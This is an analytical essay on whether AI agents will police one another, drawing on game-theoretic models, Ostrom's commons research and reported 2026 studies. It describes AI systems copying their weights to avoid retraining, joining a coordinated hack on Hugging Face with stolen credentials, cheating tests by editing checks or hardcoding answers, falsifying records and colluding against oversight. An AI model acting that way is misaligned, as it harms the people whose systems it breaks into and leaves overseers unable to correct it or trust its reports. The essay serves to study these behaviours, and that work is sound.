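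This is a security problem for the 10-unit agent too. Suppose it holds 14 units and faces an 8% risk of ever falling below 10, and each doubling of its holdings halves that risk. It must grow to 112 units to reduce the risk to 1%, and to about 1.1 million to reduce it to one in a million, although its goal still requires only 10.

A small risk of punishment can eventually stop this growth, as it can with Bostrom's paperclip counter. Once the agent holds 112 units, further growth can lower its risk by at most 1 percentage point, so a 2% chance that growing will provoke others to destroy it is enough to make it stop. An agent with 14 units has more to gain from growing because its risk is still 8%. Bounded agents are therefore hardest to restrain when they feel least safe, and a nearby expansionist would make them all feel less safe.

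Policing can start such an arms race. Ten agents with 4 spare units each can together raise 40 units against an expansionist. To match one with 80, each would need 8 spare units, so it would have to hold 18 units instead of 14 before the fight began. Other agents may not be able to tell whether an agent is building up reserves to attack or to defend. If two agents each feel safe only when they hold more than the other, neither can stop adding to its reserves. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma.

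A self-interested police force might also turn on people. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even a satisfied AI could see humanity as a threat, because people might build a rival superintelligence. The developer is also a threat to an AI that expects to be retrained. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to copy its weights out of its developer's control. It tried to do so 35–80% of the time in one setting where it had learned that new training might change its values, compared with 0.5% of the time without that information. The researchers arranged the opportunity and tested this in one model, but the result suggests that an AI may break rules to protect what it has, without wanting more of anything.

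Sekatskaya concludes that developers should stop relying on coercion and offer AIs a mutually beneficial social contract. That could remove one motive for defensive expansion, but an AI might still fear other AIs unless somebody enforced the contract against them. The contract would also give people less power to correct an AI that had already started expanding.

Salib and Goldstein would keep more control, letting AIs own property but giving them no right to copy themselves, improve their own abilities or keep their activities private. A frightened agent might well try all three. Salib and Goldstein would also base penalties on how much a violation helped an AI become ungovernable, since early steps may harm nobody. Such rules could stop an arms race among bounded agents, but they would also stop the agents from protecting themselves, so the agents would have to trust people to protect them.

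### The dispute over AIs checking AIs

The science fiction writer David Brin argues in *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* that soon only AIs will be fast enough to catch other AIs cheating. He wants them to compete and report each other, as rival people and organisations do. For this to work, each AI must be a distinct individual with a verifiable identity, and they must be roughly equal in ability. *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin, 2023) contrasts this arrangement with three that he thinks lead to disaster: AIs kept as corporate slaves, spreading endlessly as blobs, or merged into a single dominant system. By 2026 he was calling for a unique digital licence for every agent and for "white hat" AIs to fight harmful ones (Techstrong TV, *The 50-Year Mistake*, 2026).

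Identities would help enforcers punish the right agent, but Brin's rewards may undermine the equality he wants. In his WIRED article, Brin suggests rewarding AIs that stop wrongdoing with memory, processing power or physical resources. An agent that needs 10 units and has 14 wouldn't value any more, so the reward would mostly attract agents that want more. If each successful report uses up 3 units and earns 5, an agent that starts with 14 will have 54 after 20 reports. Rewarding enforcers with something that doesn't help them grow would avoid this, although it isn't obvious what an ambitious AI would accept instead.

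The engineer Eric Drexler bases his case on design rather than reward. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he argues that people can get reliable work from AIs they don't trust by having different systems propose plans, criticise them and carry them out. He lists conditions that make collusion harder:

- many systems have to take part;
- a single defector is enough to expose the plot;
- the systems have different histories and conflicting objectives;
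- they can communicate only through limited channels;
- each decision stands alone, so no system can return a favour later;
- they don't share knowledge of their circumstances.

Suppose 20 AIs review a dangerous plan, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 99% if they decide independently, but 20% if they are copies that always decide alike, no matter how many copies there are.

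The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked under nearly the opposite conditions. They shared a message board, and the attack did not need all of them to cooperate. It went ahead even though about 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board did not join, which suggests that having many agents does not by itself give much protection.

Yudkowsky thinks superintelligent AIs would find a way around such arrangements. If 20 of them would all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, he considers it hubris to expect people to trap them into betrayal. The AIs could predict each other's choices well enough to cooperate with those that would cooperate in return. People couldn't predict the AIs this well, so people would be left out of the cooperation. He accepts that weaker AIs might fail to cooperate, but doubts that they could protect anyone from the stronger AIs that followed.

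Holden Karnofsky, who has written about AI risk, makes a more conditional argument. He assumes that AIs coordinate against humanity and asks whether they could win. He thinks they could, even with no more than human ability, because there might be hundreds of millions of them. Spreading AIs among many companies and governments would not create a useful balance of power if the AIs were all willing to work together. He does not try to show there that they would be willing.

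Drexler and Yudkowsky are partly discussing different kinds of system. Drexler's conditions are easiest to impose on systems that answer separate questions and have no private channel. Yudkowsky has in mind something closer to an agent that works for weeks, remembers what happened and sends messages to other agents. Developers are building the second kind because customers want it, so the conditions Drexler considers practical may not prevail.

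Satiable goals reduce what an AI can gain from a conspiracy. Suppose an agent with 14 units has a 70% chance of keeping them under the present order. Conspirators offer it 50 units if their takeover succeeds, which they think is 60% likely, but it will lose everything if the takeover fails. An agent that values every unit equally should join, because its expected holdings are 30 units if it joins and 9.8 if it doesn't. An agent that needs only 10 units should refuse, because joining would lower its chance of having enough from 70% to 60%.

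The agent would also have a reason to expose the plot if the takeover threatened its 10 units and reporting were safe. But if the conspirators had an 80% chance of winning and it trusted them to keep their word, it should join them. Satisfied agents are a useful check while a takeover looks risky, but they offer little protection against one that is likely to succeed. People can strengthen this check by making the present order safer for these agents.

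### Policing because of training or instructions

The arguments above concern policing from self-interest. A developer can also train or instruct an agent to report misconduct, and such an agent needs no stake of its own. It might report an intrusion minutes before its own run ends, or refuse a guarantee of 10 units because it isn't policing to protect itself. Drexler's reviewers are another example, since people give them the job of checking other systems.

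Policing out of self-interest and policing because of training can look identical until circumstances change. Testers could show an agent many similar violations, only some of which threaten its own resources. A self-interested agent should respond mainly to those, while a well-trained one should respond to all of them. Testers could also offer the agent protection in return for its silence. Without such tests, a developer might wrongly conclude that an agent guarding its own server would also guard everyone else's.

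An agent trained to police others may learn to report only the violations that appeared in training, or stop reporting when it conflicts with finishing a task. If training rewards every report, the agent may make false accusations. The owner of an expansionist agent could also instruct its other agents to ignore that agent's violations. This would not work on an agent that polices others to protect itself.

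A developer could combine the two by giving a satiable agent what it wants on condition that it reports what it sees. The agent would then earn its 10 units by policing. This would go further than Redwood Research's proposal, which makes compensation depend only on the AI's own good behaviour. The developer would also need to find out when an agent had failed to report something it saw.

The wording of an agent's duty to police others matters as much as its motive. An agent told to make sure that no other agent ever expands can never be certain it has succeeded, so it may gather resources without limit to watch and overpower everyone else. An agent told to report any breach it comes across in its work, and to leave the response to people, has a duty it can finish.

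## What AI agents do when other agents break the rules

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was planned on a message board with roughly 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined in. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that alerted a human to other agents' hacking or cheating, or considered doing so. They found three to six that considered it and none that did.

One alert might have been enough. If each of the 1,200 agents had an independent 0.25% chance of alerting a human, the chance of at least one alert would have been about 95%. Each agent's real chance must have been very low, or the agents must have tended to make the same choice. Both are plausible, because about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one OpenAI research model.

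### Why agents joined in

Wijk and colleagues examined 533 agents that were active in the peak period and had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% quickly joined, though some soon moved on to other work. Participation rose steeply from about 20% once one agent had shown that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scoring program or access to it, 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials, 25 were following another agent's assignment, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Many had several motives. An AI model sorted the motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the results in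 detail.

Most of the few agents that considered alerting a human didn't do so, either because they thought it wasn't their task or because they saw no easy way to do it. Those that saw no easy way didn't look for another. One asked itself whether it could notify anyone and answered, "No user." Some agents posted their concerns on the message board instead. One that saw a private key in some logs posted a call for urgent containment, which went to the group that had probably exposed the key.

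A few agents did hold back. One concluded that another agent was uploading malicious datasets and decided not to get involved. A second agent had a key that let it reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines, but left them running for ethical reasons, though it kept using stolen credentials.

An agent that had gained access to somebody's email account asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. A second agent, called 38148C, vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security, and the first agent obeyed. 38148C may well be the agent that had found the stolen Hugging Face credentials and built the first malicious dataset. If so, it was enforcing a rule against deceiving people while it broke the rule against hacking.

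### Rules that served the breach

The agents policed each other when their actions affected shared work. They posted HOLD to stop others from changing a shared file, and VETO to block a proposal. One agent wanted to replace a missing file that belonged to an unresponsive teammate. It announced a countdown, waited for objections, and went ahead when none came. When the teammate returned, it thanked the agent. The system didn't always work. Another agent, for example, allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before it acted.

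After an agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check the sender. At least 19 agents published keys by the end of that day.

Some agents also risked ruining their own chance of passing the test by running experiments whose results might help others cheat. When one hesitated, another urged it to "please honor commit". Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that left the useful work to others and concentrated on their own tasks. Some of this joint work was meant to make the agents' records misleading.

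Many of the volunteers sacrificed less than it appears, because they had little of their computing budget left or believed they had already disqualified themselves. One agent with a very large budget took more persuading, but agreed after reasoning that its prospects might already be close to zero.

Boyd and Richerson showed that punishment can stabilise any norm, including a harmful one. The agents on the board watched over shared resources, challenged each other and made sacrifices for their group. Policing requires these habits, but the agents used them on behalf of a group that was breaking in.

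This evidence comes from one developer's models in one unusual setting. The transcripts came from agents that had found the board, so they can't show how many of the tens of thousands of other agents in the tests would have refused to join. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they readily accepted assignments, but the investigation did not cover that question.

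Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, some of which were many millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text a model processes). Copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. Sol could have missed agents that considered raising an alert. It is less likely to have missed an alert that reached a human, since OpenAI began to discover its own part in the attack only on 19 July.

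### A teammate that admits to cheating

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, studied agents that did have an easy way to report. They formed 420 teams of three agents, using seven AI models but only one per team. Every agent had to write a short program that passed five tests, one of which contradicted the instructions. For example, a program for identifying leap years had to pass a test that wrongly treated 1900 as a leap year. An agent could pass all five tests only by cheating, either by changing the faulty test or writing the expected answer into the program. Each agent wrote a report to its user when it finished.

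Each team had a fourth member that followed a script. In a third of the teams, it posted in the team chat that it had cheated and that "everyone does it". In another third, it posted that it had left the faulty test failing and explained why in its report. In the rest, it stayed silent. The researchers also told half the teams that a human auditor reviewed the chat.

When the fourth member admitted to cheating, Claude Opus 5.5 agents mentioned it in 90% of their reports when there was no auditor and 97% when there was one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents mentioned it in 87% of their reports in both conditions. No other model did so in more than 20% of its reports. The published percentages imply that the two Claude models reported the cheating in 108 of 120 cases, and the other five models in 18 of 300.

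The gap exists partly because some agents never read the message. Sixty of the 300 were GPT-5.6 Sol agents, and all of them submitted their work as soon as their tests passed, without reading it. Agents that had just cheated may also have had reason to keep quiet about a teammate that did the same. The Claude agents never cheated, while the other models cheated in 77% to 100% of cases in these teams, so the experiment can't show whether those models would report a teammate's cheating if they had behaved honestly themselves.

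Agents mentioned the cheat in 31% of reports when they expected an auditor and 29% when they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. But agents in the audited teams were about twice as likely to post about their own tasks (6.3% against 3.2%), which their instructions forbade. Most of these posts pointed out the faulty test, and some were addressed to the team lead. Ozer and colleagues suggest that the agents treated the auditor as someone to report to. If so, a named recipient might encourage agents to report problems more than the threat of surveillance does.

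The fourth member also affected whether the others cheated. Across all models, 63% of agents cheated when it was silent, 66% when it admitted to cheating and 56% when it said it had been honest. The effect was much larger on models that were undecided. DeepSeek V4 Pro agents cheated 78% of the time when the fourth member was silent, 98% when it admitted to cheating and 45% when it said it had been honest. Among the DeepSeek agents that cheated, 36% called it normal practice after the admission, compared with 2% when the fourth member was silent. This resembles the Hugging Face attacker that continued because its peers were doing it.

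An agent that refuses to cheat can therefore restrain others without punishing anyone, but only if it tells them it is refusing. Only two agents, both Claude Opus, replied to the agent that cheated and urged it to tell its user. The instruction not to discuss tasks may have kept others quiet.

This experiment made reporting about as easy as it could be. The cheating agent confessed and couldn't retaliate, and the other agent only had to add one sentence to a report it was already required to write. The results show that some models will report a peer when doing so is easy and safe, but not how the same models would behave if reporting used up resources or exposed them to an attack.

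### Refusing to trade

Agents can also punish others by refusing to deal with them. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) simulated 100 farms run by agents using OpenAI's gpt-6-luna model. Half grew barley and half grew hops, and each needed a partner with the other crop to make beer. An agent then decided how much of its beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion.

In every round, 40 farms closed and new ones replaced them. Agents that invested more in expansion were more likely to win a new farm. Each agent followed a short written constitution, which its new farms inherited. Agents revised their constitutions after every round, and each farm also had a 25% chance of having one of its principles rewritten from scratch. Selection and drift therefore both made generosity harder to sustain.

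Agents could read a potential partner's constitution before deciding whether to trade. Chassang compared four starting constitutions, running each ten times for 100 rounds:

- Altruists sent at least half of their beer to humans and had no rule against trading with anyone.
- Enforcers did the same, but refused partners that didn't commit to sending at least 40% to humans.
- Norm enforcers also refused partners that had no such rule about whom they traded with.
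- Pragmatic norm enforcers applied all these restrictions only if farms had sent more than 40% of their beer to humans on average in the previous round. Otherwise, they accepted any partner that sent something. They also sent less themselves, 30%, when their partner didn't commit to sharing.

| Starting constitution | Trades completed | Beer produced | Beer sent to humans | Share sent to humans |
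|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 99% | 17,016 | 2,371 | 14% |
| Enforcer | 92% | 15,787 | 3,412 | 22% |
| Norm enforcer | 76% | 13,034 | 3,472 | 27% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 77% | 13,162 | 4,334 | 33% |

Under simple enforcement, humans received 44% more beer than they did from altruists, although the farms produced 7% less. The norm enforcers' stricter rule raised humans' share but blocked so many trades that the amount humans received hardly changed. Pragmatic norm enforcers produced about as much as norm enforcers and sent humans 25% more, but with ten runs each, the statistical evidence for the 25% difference is borderline.

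None of the constitutions kept agents generous. By the last 20 rounds, farms that had started with any of the first three were sending only about 6% of their beer to humans. Pragmatic norm enforcers shared more throughout, but their sharing also declined. Agents usually abandoned sharing gradually, by weakening their commitments, adding conditions, or replacing them with advice about seeds and growth. Refusing trades was supposed to protect the sharing norm, but many agents were still doing it after most of the sharing had stopped.

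Second-order free-riding helps explain why simple enforcement fails. An enforcer that drops its rule against selfish partners still sends beer to humans, so other enforcers keep trading with it, and it can now trade with selfish agents too. Norm enforcers prevent this by refusing partners that don't enforce, but they need to be common to succeed.

Chassang works out how common they must be in a simpler mathematical version. Suppose that a fraction u of agents are selfish and invest all their beer, while the rest are norm enforcers that send a fraction s to humans. Norm enforcers refuse to trade with selfish agents, so each type trades only with its own kind. On average, a selfish agent invests u and a norm enforcer invests (1 − s)(1 − u). Norm enforcers gain ground only when

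u < (1 − s) / (2 − s).

Sending beer to humans makes it easier for selfish agents to defeat the enforcement of the agents that police them. If the enforcing agents send half of their beer, they lose ground once more than a third of agents are selfish, whereas they could hold out until half of the population was selfish if they sent none.

Pragmatic norm enforcers avoid this problem by sharing, and excluding others, only when they are in a large enough majority. This helps them survive, but they also send humans less just when selfish agents are common. A human inspector might find it hard to tell this temporary retreat from a permanent loss of commitment.

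Competition between groups, which Boyd and colleagues relied on, wouldn't solve the problem, because sending beer to humans doesn't help a group of farms grow. A norm that benefits people has to survive even though it holds back every agent that follows it.

Refusing to trade also works only on agents that need partners. Chassang accepts that this kind of enforcement can't succeed if production becomes heavily concentrated. An expansionist agent that controlled both barley and hops could make beer without anyone's consent. Refusing to trade is therefore most useful before the expansionist can supply itself.

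Selfish agents are also unusually easy to identify in the farms, because every agent can read the others' constitutions. Real agents could publish their principles, but others would still have to check that those agents followed them.

### Costly sanctions and rewards

A sanction that uses up the punisher's own resources is a harder test of whether agents will police each other. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) placed language models in public goods games in which they could join an institution that sanctioned free-riders. It found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, became free-riders. Newer models may behave differently. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also reasoned at length, yet they made sacrifices for one another. Reasoning does not seem to make agents selfish in every setting, but it may help them notice when they could leave the punishing to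 others.

Complaining is much easier than sanctioning. *MoltNet* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, after posts from a token-trading scheme had taken over some of its communities. Sixty other communities discussed the scheme, and 30 of them complained about it. This suggests that agents will object to behaviour that doesn't affect their own community directly. But a complaint doesn't stop anyone from posting, and an agent that ignores complaints loses nothing unless somebody acts on them.

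Developers could instead reward agents that report misconduct. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes paying a bounty when an overseer verifies an agent's report. Suppose a report costs an agent 2 units and earns 10 if the overseer confirms it. A self-interested agent should report whenever it is more than 20% sure of being right, so up to four in five of its reports could be false alarms. Adding a fine of 5 units for each rejected report would raise that threshold to about 47%.

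Those figures leave out what the agent gains if its target suffers. For example, an agent that competes for customers benefits when a rival is suspended, even if the rival did nothing wrong. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) found that misaligned agents exploited simple enforcement mechanisms for competitive advantage without being trained or prompted to. Better-designed mechanisms resisted this in three simulated environments and penalised violations at similar or lower cost.

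*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* also suggests using "shadow agents", which watch other agents but don't compete with them for resources. This would remove the motive to sabotage a rival, though not the motive to make false reports for the reward.

### What decides whether agents police

The strongest evidence is that training affects whether an agent reports cheating. Ozer and colleagues gave seven models the same instructions and the same way to report, with no reward for doing so. Two models reported the cheat 90% of the time, and the other five reported it 6% of the time. The models differ in many ways, and nobody has isolated which part of their training matters, but the difference is too large for the wording of the task to explain. Developers were already selling all seven models.

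Instructions probably matter too, although the evidence is less direct. In Chassang's simulation, agents with a written rule to refuse certain partners followed it, at least until they revised it. In the Hugging Face attack, one of the reasons agents gave for staying silent was that reporting wasn't their task. An instruction to report might have removed that excuse. Telling agents about an auditor, as Ozer and colleagues did, is a weaker test because it doesn't ask them to report anything.

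To report misconduct, an agent also needs a way to contact someone. The agents at OpenAI saw no way to reach a human, while those in the coding experiment had to write to one. The two cases also involved mostly different models, so comparing them can't show how much difference the reporting channel made. Testers could find out by giving GPT-5.6 Sol a similar task with and without a clearly labelled way to contact a person, making sure it reads about the misconduct first.

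*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that artificial agents should be able to blow the whistle, which means breaking a duty of secrecy to protect the public. An agent that can never break a rule couldn't do this. But if an agent may break rules whenever it believes the public interest requires it, it could do serious harm by mistake. The Claude agent that sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police might have done such harm. An approved reporting channel avoids much of this conflict, because the agent can report without breaking a rule and a person can check the claim before acting. If the channel leads only to the developer, though, a report could have the same outcome as OpenAI's June alert.

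The role of incentives is the least certain. Neither the Claude agents that reported a cheat nor the OpenAI agents that stayed silent would have been rewarded for reporting. To learn whether an agent would police others even when this hindered its own work, testers could make each report use up part of the budget the agent needs for its task, then increase the amount used.

Developers may need only a few agents that readily report misconduct, as long as those agents aren't copies that always make the same choice. Ozer and colleagues suggest placing such agents in teams with agents that readily cheat.

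## Monitoring and graduated sanctions in shared resources

Some farmers, fishers and villagers have policed one another for centuries without relying on a few unusually willing informers. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied such communities in *Governing the Commons* (1990). The fishing grounds, forests and irrigation canals they shared were hard to keep people out of, and whatever one person took left less for the others. A pool of computing power shared by many AI agents presents a similar problem.

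The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) that users would ruin a shared resource unless the state or private owners controlled it, because each of them gains by taking more. Ostrom found communities in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines that had kept theirs productive for generations under rules they made and enforced themselves. She also described communities that had failed. The lasting ones tended to share eight features, which she called design principles:

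1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and members who take more also contribute more.
3. Most people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. The people who watch the resource and its users are users themselves, or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness and repetition of the offence (graduated sanctions).
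6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government accepts the community's right to make its own rules.
8. Large systems consist of smaller ones, each with its own rules.

### Watching the water in Valencia

Farmers around the Spanish city of Valencia water their fields from canals fed by the River Turia. In 1435, 84 farmers from two of the canals met in a monastery to approve written rules, and their successors were still governing the canals when Ostrom wrote. When water is short, farmers take it in a fixed order. Each may take what their crops need but may not waste water or open a gate out of turn.

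Ostrom noticed that when farmers take turns irrigating, the two most tempted to cheat are next to each other. The farmer who is finishing would like to continue, and the one who is waiting would like to start early. Each restrains the other by being there, and watching takes almost no extra effort because both came to use the water. The farmers also employ guards to patrol the canals and elect officials from among themselves to supervise the guards.

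These officials form the Water Court, which meets on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. The accused speak for themselves, and the court normally decides on the spot, applying the rules of the canal concerned. The official from that canal takes no part in the decision.

Ostrom also used fifteenth-century records from Castellón, another irrigated district up the coast. Fines there were mostly low and varied with the seriousness of the offence and the offender's ability to pay. She estimated that fewer than 1 in 100 opportunities to steal water led to a recorded theft, although the records leave out thefts that nobody noticed. The Japanese villages in her study had more explicit scales of punishment. A guard who caught someone cutting wood out of season might demand some sake, but a persistent offender could lose all contact with the other villagers and eventually be banished.

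### Why a mild first penalty can work

By the break-even formula for deterrence, a fine worth a fraction of the stolen water should deter hardly anyone unless guards catch nearly every thief. Ostrom argues that small fines can still work because most members are willing to obey as long as the others do. A small fine shows the offender, and everyone who hears about it, that somebody notices cheating, so members can follow the rules without feeling like fools. It is also easy to impose, which makes the threat believable, and it gives the offender little reason to retaliate.

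Mild first penalties also protect honest members who are falsely accused. Suppose each farmer takes 50 turns a year at the canal, with a 1% chance of a false accusation each time. If the first accusation led to expulsion, the canal would lose about 39% of its honest farmers every year. If expulsion required three accusations in a year, it would lose 1.4%. Under that rule, a farmer who stole water on half of those turns, with a 30% chance of detection each time, would still have a 99% chance of expulsion within the year.

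The drawback is delay, because at that detection rate a thief steals ten times on average before the third detection. Ten small thefts do little lasting harm to a canal. If each theft made an AI agent 1% larger, ten would make it about 10% larger, but if each doubled its size, it would end up 1,024 times as large.

### How strong the evidence is

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992) reports laboratory tests of communication and sanctions. Groups of eight people chose how much to invest in a shared resource that paid less as total investment rose. With neither communication nor sanctions, groups with plenty to invest earned about 21% of the possible gains. When members could fine each other but not talk, groups earned 37%, but only 9% after subtracting the fines and the fees for imposing them. Groups that talked and chose to adopt their own system of fines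 earned 93%, or 90% after those deductions.

But few groups faced that choice, and those that adopted fines may have been more cooperative from the start. Abatayo and Lynham addressed this problem in *Endogenous vs. Exogenous Regulations in the Commons* (2016) by giving some groups the same rules that other groups had chosen. People took about the same amount whether their rules were chosen or imposed, unless the groups that chose their rules could also talk. So talking may account for much of the benefit that people attribute to self-government. Like the punishment experiments with public goods, these results give little support to fines on their own.

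Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 studies of real communities and judged Ostrom's principles well supported. They also split three of the principles into two parts each, separating, for example, the monitoring of users from the monitoring of the resource. In *Local Enforcement and Better Forests* (2005), Gibson, Williams and Ostrom studied 178 groups of forest users and found that regular monitoring was associated with forests in better condition. Baggio and colleagues (2016) compared 69 fisheries, forests and irrigation systems and found that monitoring mattered more for resources that stay in one place, while clear membership mattered more for those that move, such as fish. AI agents can use computers almost anywhere, so their case is probably closer to a fishery than to an irrigation system.

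Critics often object that Ostrom derived the principles mainly from communities that had survived. If 80% of all communities started with mild fines, about 80% of the survivors would do so too, even if the fines made no difference. Her failed cases and the later reviews partly address this, but researchers are still more likely to find and study a community that has lasted. Low offending could also lead to mild penalties, since a community with few offenders can be lenient without much risk. The case for monitoring is stronger than the case for starting with small penalties, because comparisons across many groups support monitoring and there is a clear explanation of why it would work.

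### Who counts as one member

A Valencian farmer's right to water belongs to a plot of land, which the farmer can't copy or move to escape a fine, whereas an AI agent can copy itself and move. If every copy has its own record and expulsion follows the third offence, 1,000 copies can receive 2,000 mild penalties before any is expelled. An owner who replaced each copy after its second penalty would avoid expulsion entirely.

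Enforcers could instead keep one record for each model or owner, but they would have to judge it by the rate of accusations rather than the number. If monitors wrongly accused honest copies 1% of the time, a fleet of 1,000 honest copies would attract about ten false accusations for every task they all did. If a fifth of the copies cheated and monitors caught 30% of those, there would be about 68 accusations. A shared record can therefore reveal cheating that no single copy's record would prove, provided that the owner can't register the copies under different names.

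*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a system that would give an agent's owner something to lose, even if penalties did not deter the agent itself. The system would link every agent to a responsible person or organisation, and any agent or tool it created would inherit the link. Agents would have to put down a deposit to join, and penalties would rise from a warning to confiscation to freezing the agent. A blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together, would store the rules and important transactions.

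Like other penalties, a deposit deters theft only when the agent expects to lose more than it gains. If an agent has a 50% chance of losing a $1,000 deposit and keeps what it took either way, the deposit deters only thefts worth less than $500. The system also can't deter an agent that stays unregistered and uses stolen servers, unless the agent needs to trade with members.

AgentCity matches each of Ostrom's eight principles to a part of its design. For example, software detects unusual behaviour and people settle disputes. But nobody has shown that the whole system works. Ruan and Zhang had completed only pilot runs with five agents, and their main experiment, with 200, was still in progress. Enforcement would also be underfunded under their default settings, because fees and confiscated deposits would bring in $51,000 a month, while rewards for governance work, insurance and transaction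 subsidies would cost $98,700.

### Seeing what agents use

A farmer can see when the water stops arriving, but an AI agent usually can't see how much computing power or money another agent uses. The cloud company can see the computing use, and the bank can see the spending. Developers could imitate the canal by having agents take turns on the same processors, so that the next agent in the queue would notice if the previous one failed to release them. This would reveal overuse of the shared processors, but not the use of machines that an agent had rented or broken into elsewhere.

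Monitors also have to check the right record. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) gave an AI agent a confidential file and a choice of specialists to handle it. The rules prohibited sending the file to an outside specialist without approval or authorised removal of the sensitive content, but using one often earned the agent more. When the agent's instructions omitted the rules and no guard was in place, it sent the file out improperly in 46 of 384 trials.

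A software guard that checked the file's current label reduced this to 22, all in a set of 96 trials where an ordinary change, such as relabelling the file, could make the restriction seem to disappear. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, was responsible for 18 of them. A second guard checked the file's original restrictions and any genuine approvals. It blocked prohibited actions in 51 of 384 trials, and none took effect. In 44 of those 51, the agent then finished the task within the rules.

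The guard blocked actions without punishing the agent, much like the mildest step on a graduated scale. Most agents corrected themselves when the guard was sound. The weaker guard blocked something in 32 trials, and in 8 of those the agent later broke the rule. A mild first response gives a determined offender another try, so it is safe only if the next attempt is also likely to fail.

A detailed written rule did as well as the better guard, with no prohibited attempts in 384 trials, although the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Only one AI agent made decisions in each trial, so the experiment can't show whether agents would watch one another.

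Publishing a limit can slightly change what agents ask for. In a separate test, four agents shared 100 units of computing power, with a limit of 30 each. Agents that needed less than 30 and served only their own principals asked for exactly 30 in none of 256 requests when the limit was hidden, and in seven when it was visible. Among agents told to maximise everyone's welfare, the number rose from two to 16. A short instruction to request only what the task needed brought both numbers down to zero.

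### Repeated dealings and single grabs

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, in which AI agents fish from a shared lake whose remaining stock doubles each round, up to a limit. Even the best models of the time sustained the stock in fewer than 54% of runs. Many later models manage such a resource well when all the agents have equal power, so researchers have started to vary who holds power and who makes the rules.

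In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents share a pool worth 120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they left each round doubled, up to 120, but the pool collapsed if they left less than 12. When each agent could take at most 30 and all chose at once, five of the six models in the main results kept the pool going in every run. Borah then let one agent choose last, after seeing what the others had taken. If this "boss" could still take only 30, the models' survival rate fell by an average of 53%. If a "king" could take everything that was left, it fell by 77%, and by 87% if the king could also lie about the size of the pool.

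The limit on the boss gives the others time to react. Suppose three agents take 15 each from the full pool, leaving 75. A boss that takes 30 leaves 45, which grows to 90. If everyone takes the same amounts again, 15 remains and grows to 30, and the pool is gone in the third round. The others have two rounds to warn, fine or exclude the boss. A king that takes 64 in the first round leaves 11, and the pool collapses at once, so rising penalties come too late to protect it.

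GPT-5 kept the pool going in all five runs with a boss, where the limit applied, and in none with a king. Other models failed even with the limit, so the limit alone was not enough. No agent in the experiment could punish another, and the models were old by late 2026, but the arithmetic applies to any agent. Graduated sanctions need a hard limit on how much an agent can take in a single step.

Graduated sanctions also work only if the offender expects to keep using the resource. In runs where the pool survived under a king, GPT-4o and o3 kings took little at first and then a large share in the final round, when nobody could respond. Valencian farmers expect to share a canal for the rest of their lives, whereas many AI agents run for only hours or days. For such agents, enforcers would have to penalise something that lasts longer, such as the owner's deposit, the developer's licence or the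 model itself.

### Expulsion and the right to a hearing

Mild sanctions work only if members will also use severe ones when necessary. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents in a GovSim fishery wrote laws as short computer programs, voted on them and lived under them. A law could limit catches, fine agents, redistribute savings or expel a member. When there were enough fish for everyone, the group survived and nobody starved in 75% of runs with lawmaking, compared with 52.5% without it. With 40 runs of each kind, the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake couldn't feed all five, the share rose only from zero to 2.5% with lawmaking.

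The agents often proposed expelling somebody but rarely approved it. They passed 35% of proposed catch limits, but only 1.6% of expulsions when the preview showed who would be expelled. Rehm then took one such law and varied when it would take effect. Agents approved it 8% of the time when it would expel a named member immediately, and 55% when the expulsion would happen later and the preview named nobody. Most who voted on the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they had not overlooked it.

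This suggests that groups should agree on severe punishments before anyone offends, as communities with written scales of penalties do. But Rehm's agents were choosing someone to expel because there was too little food, and the victim had done nothing wrong, so they might be more willing to expel a thief.

Another of Rehm's results supports this reading. Telling agents that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning lowered their support for expelling another agent by 28 percentage points. The law they were voting on met none of these requirements. Telling them that the expelled agent would not survive lowered support by only 10 points. An agent that cares this much about procedure may be less likely to help punish an innocent one, though an expansionist agent could use its right to a warning and a hearing to gain time.

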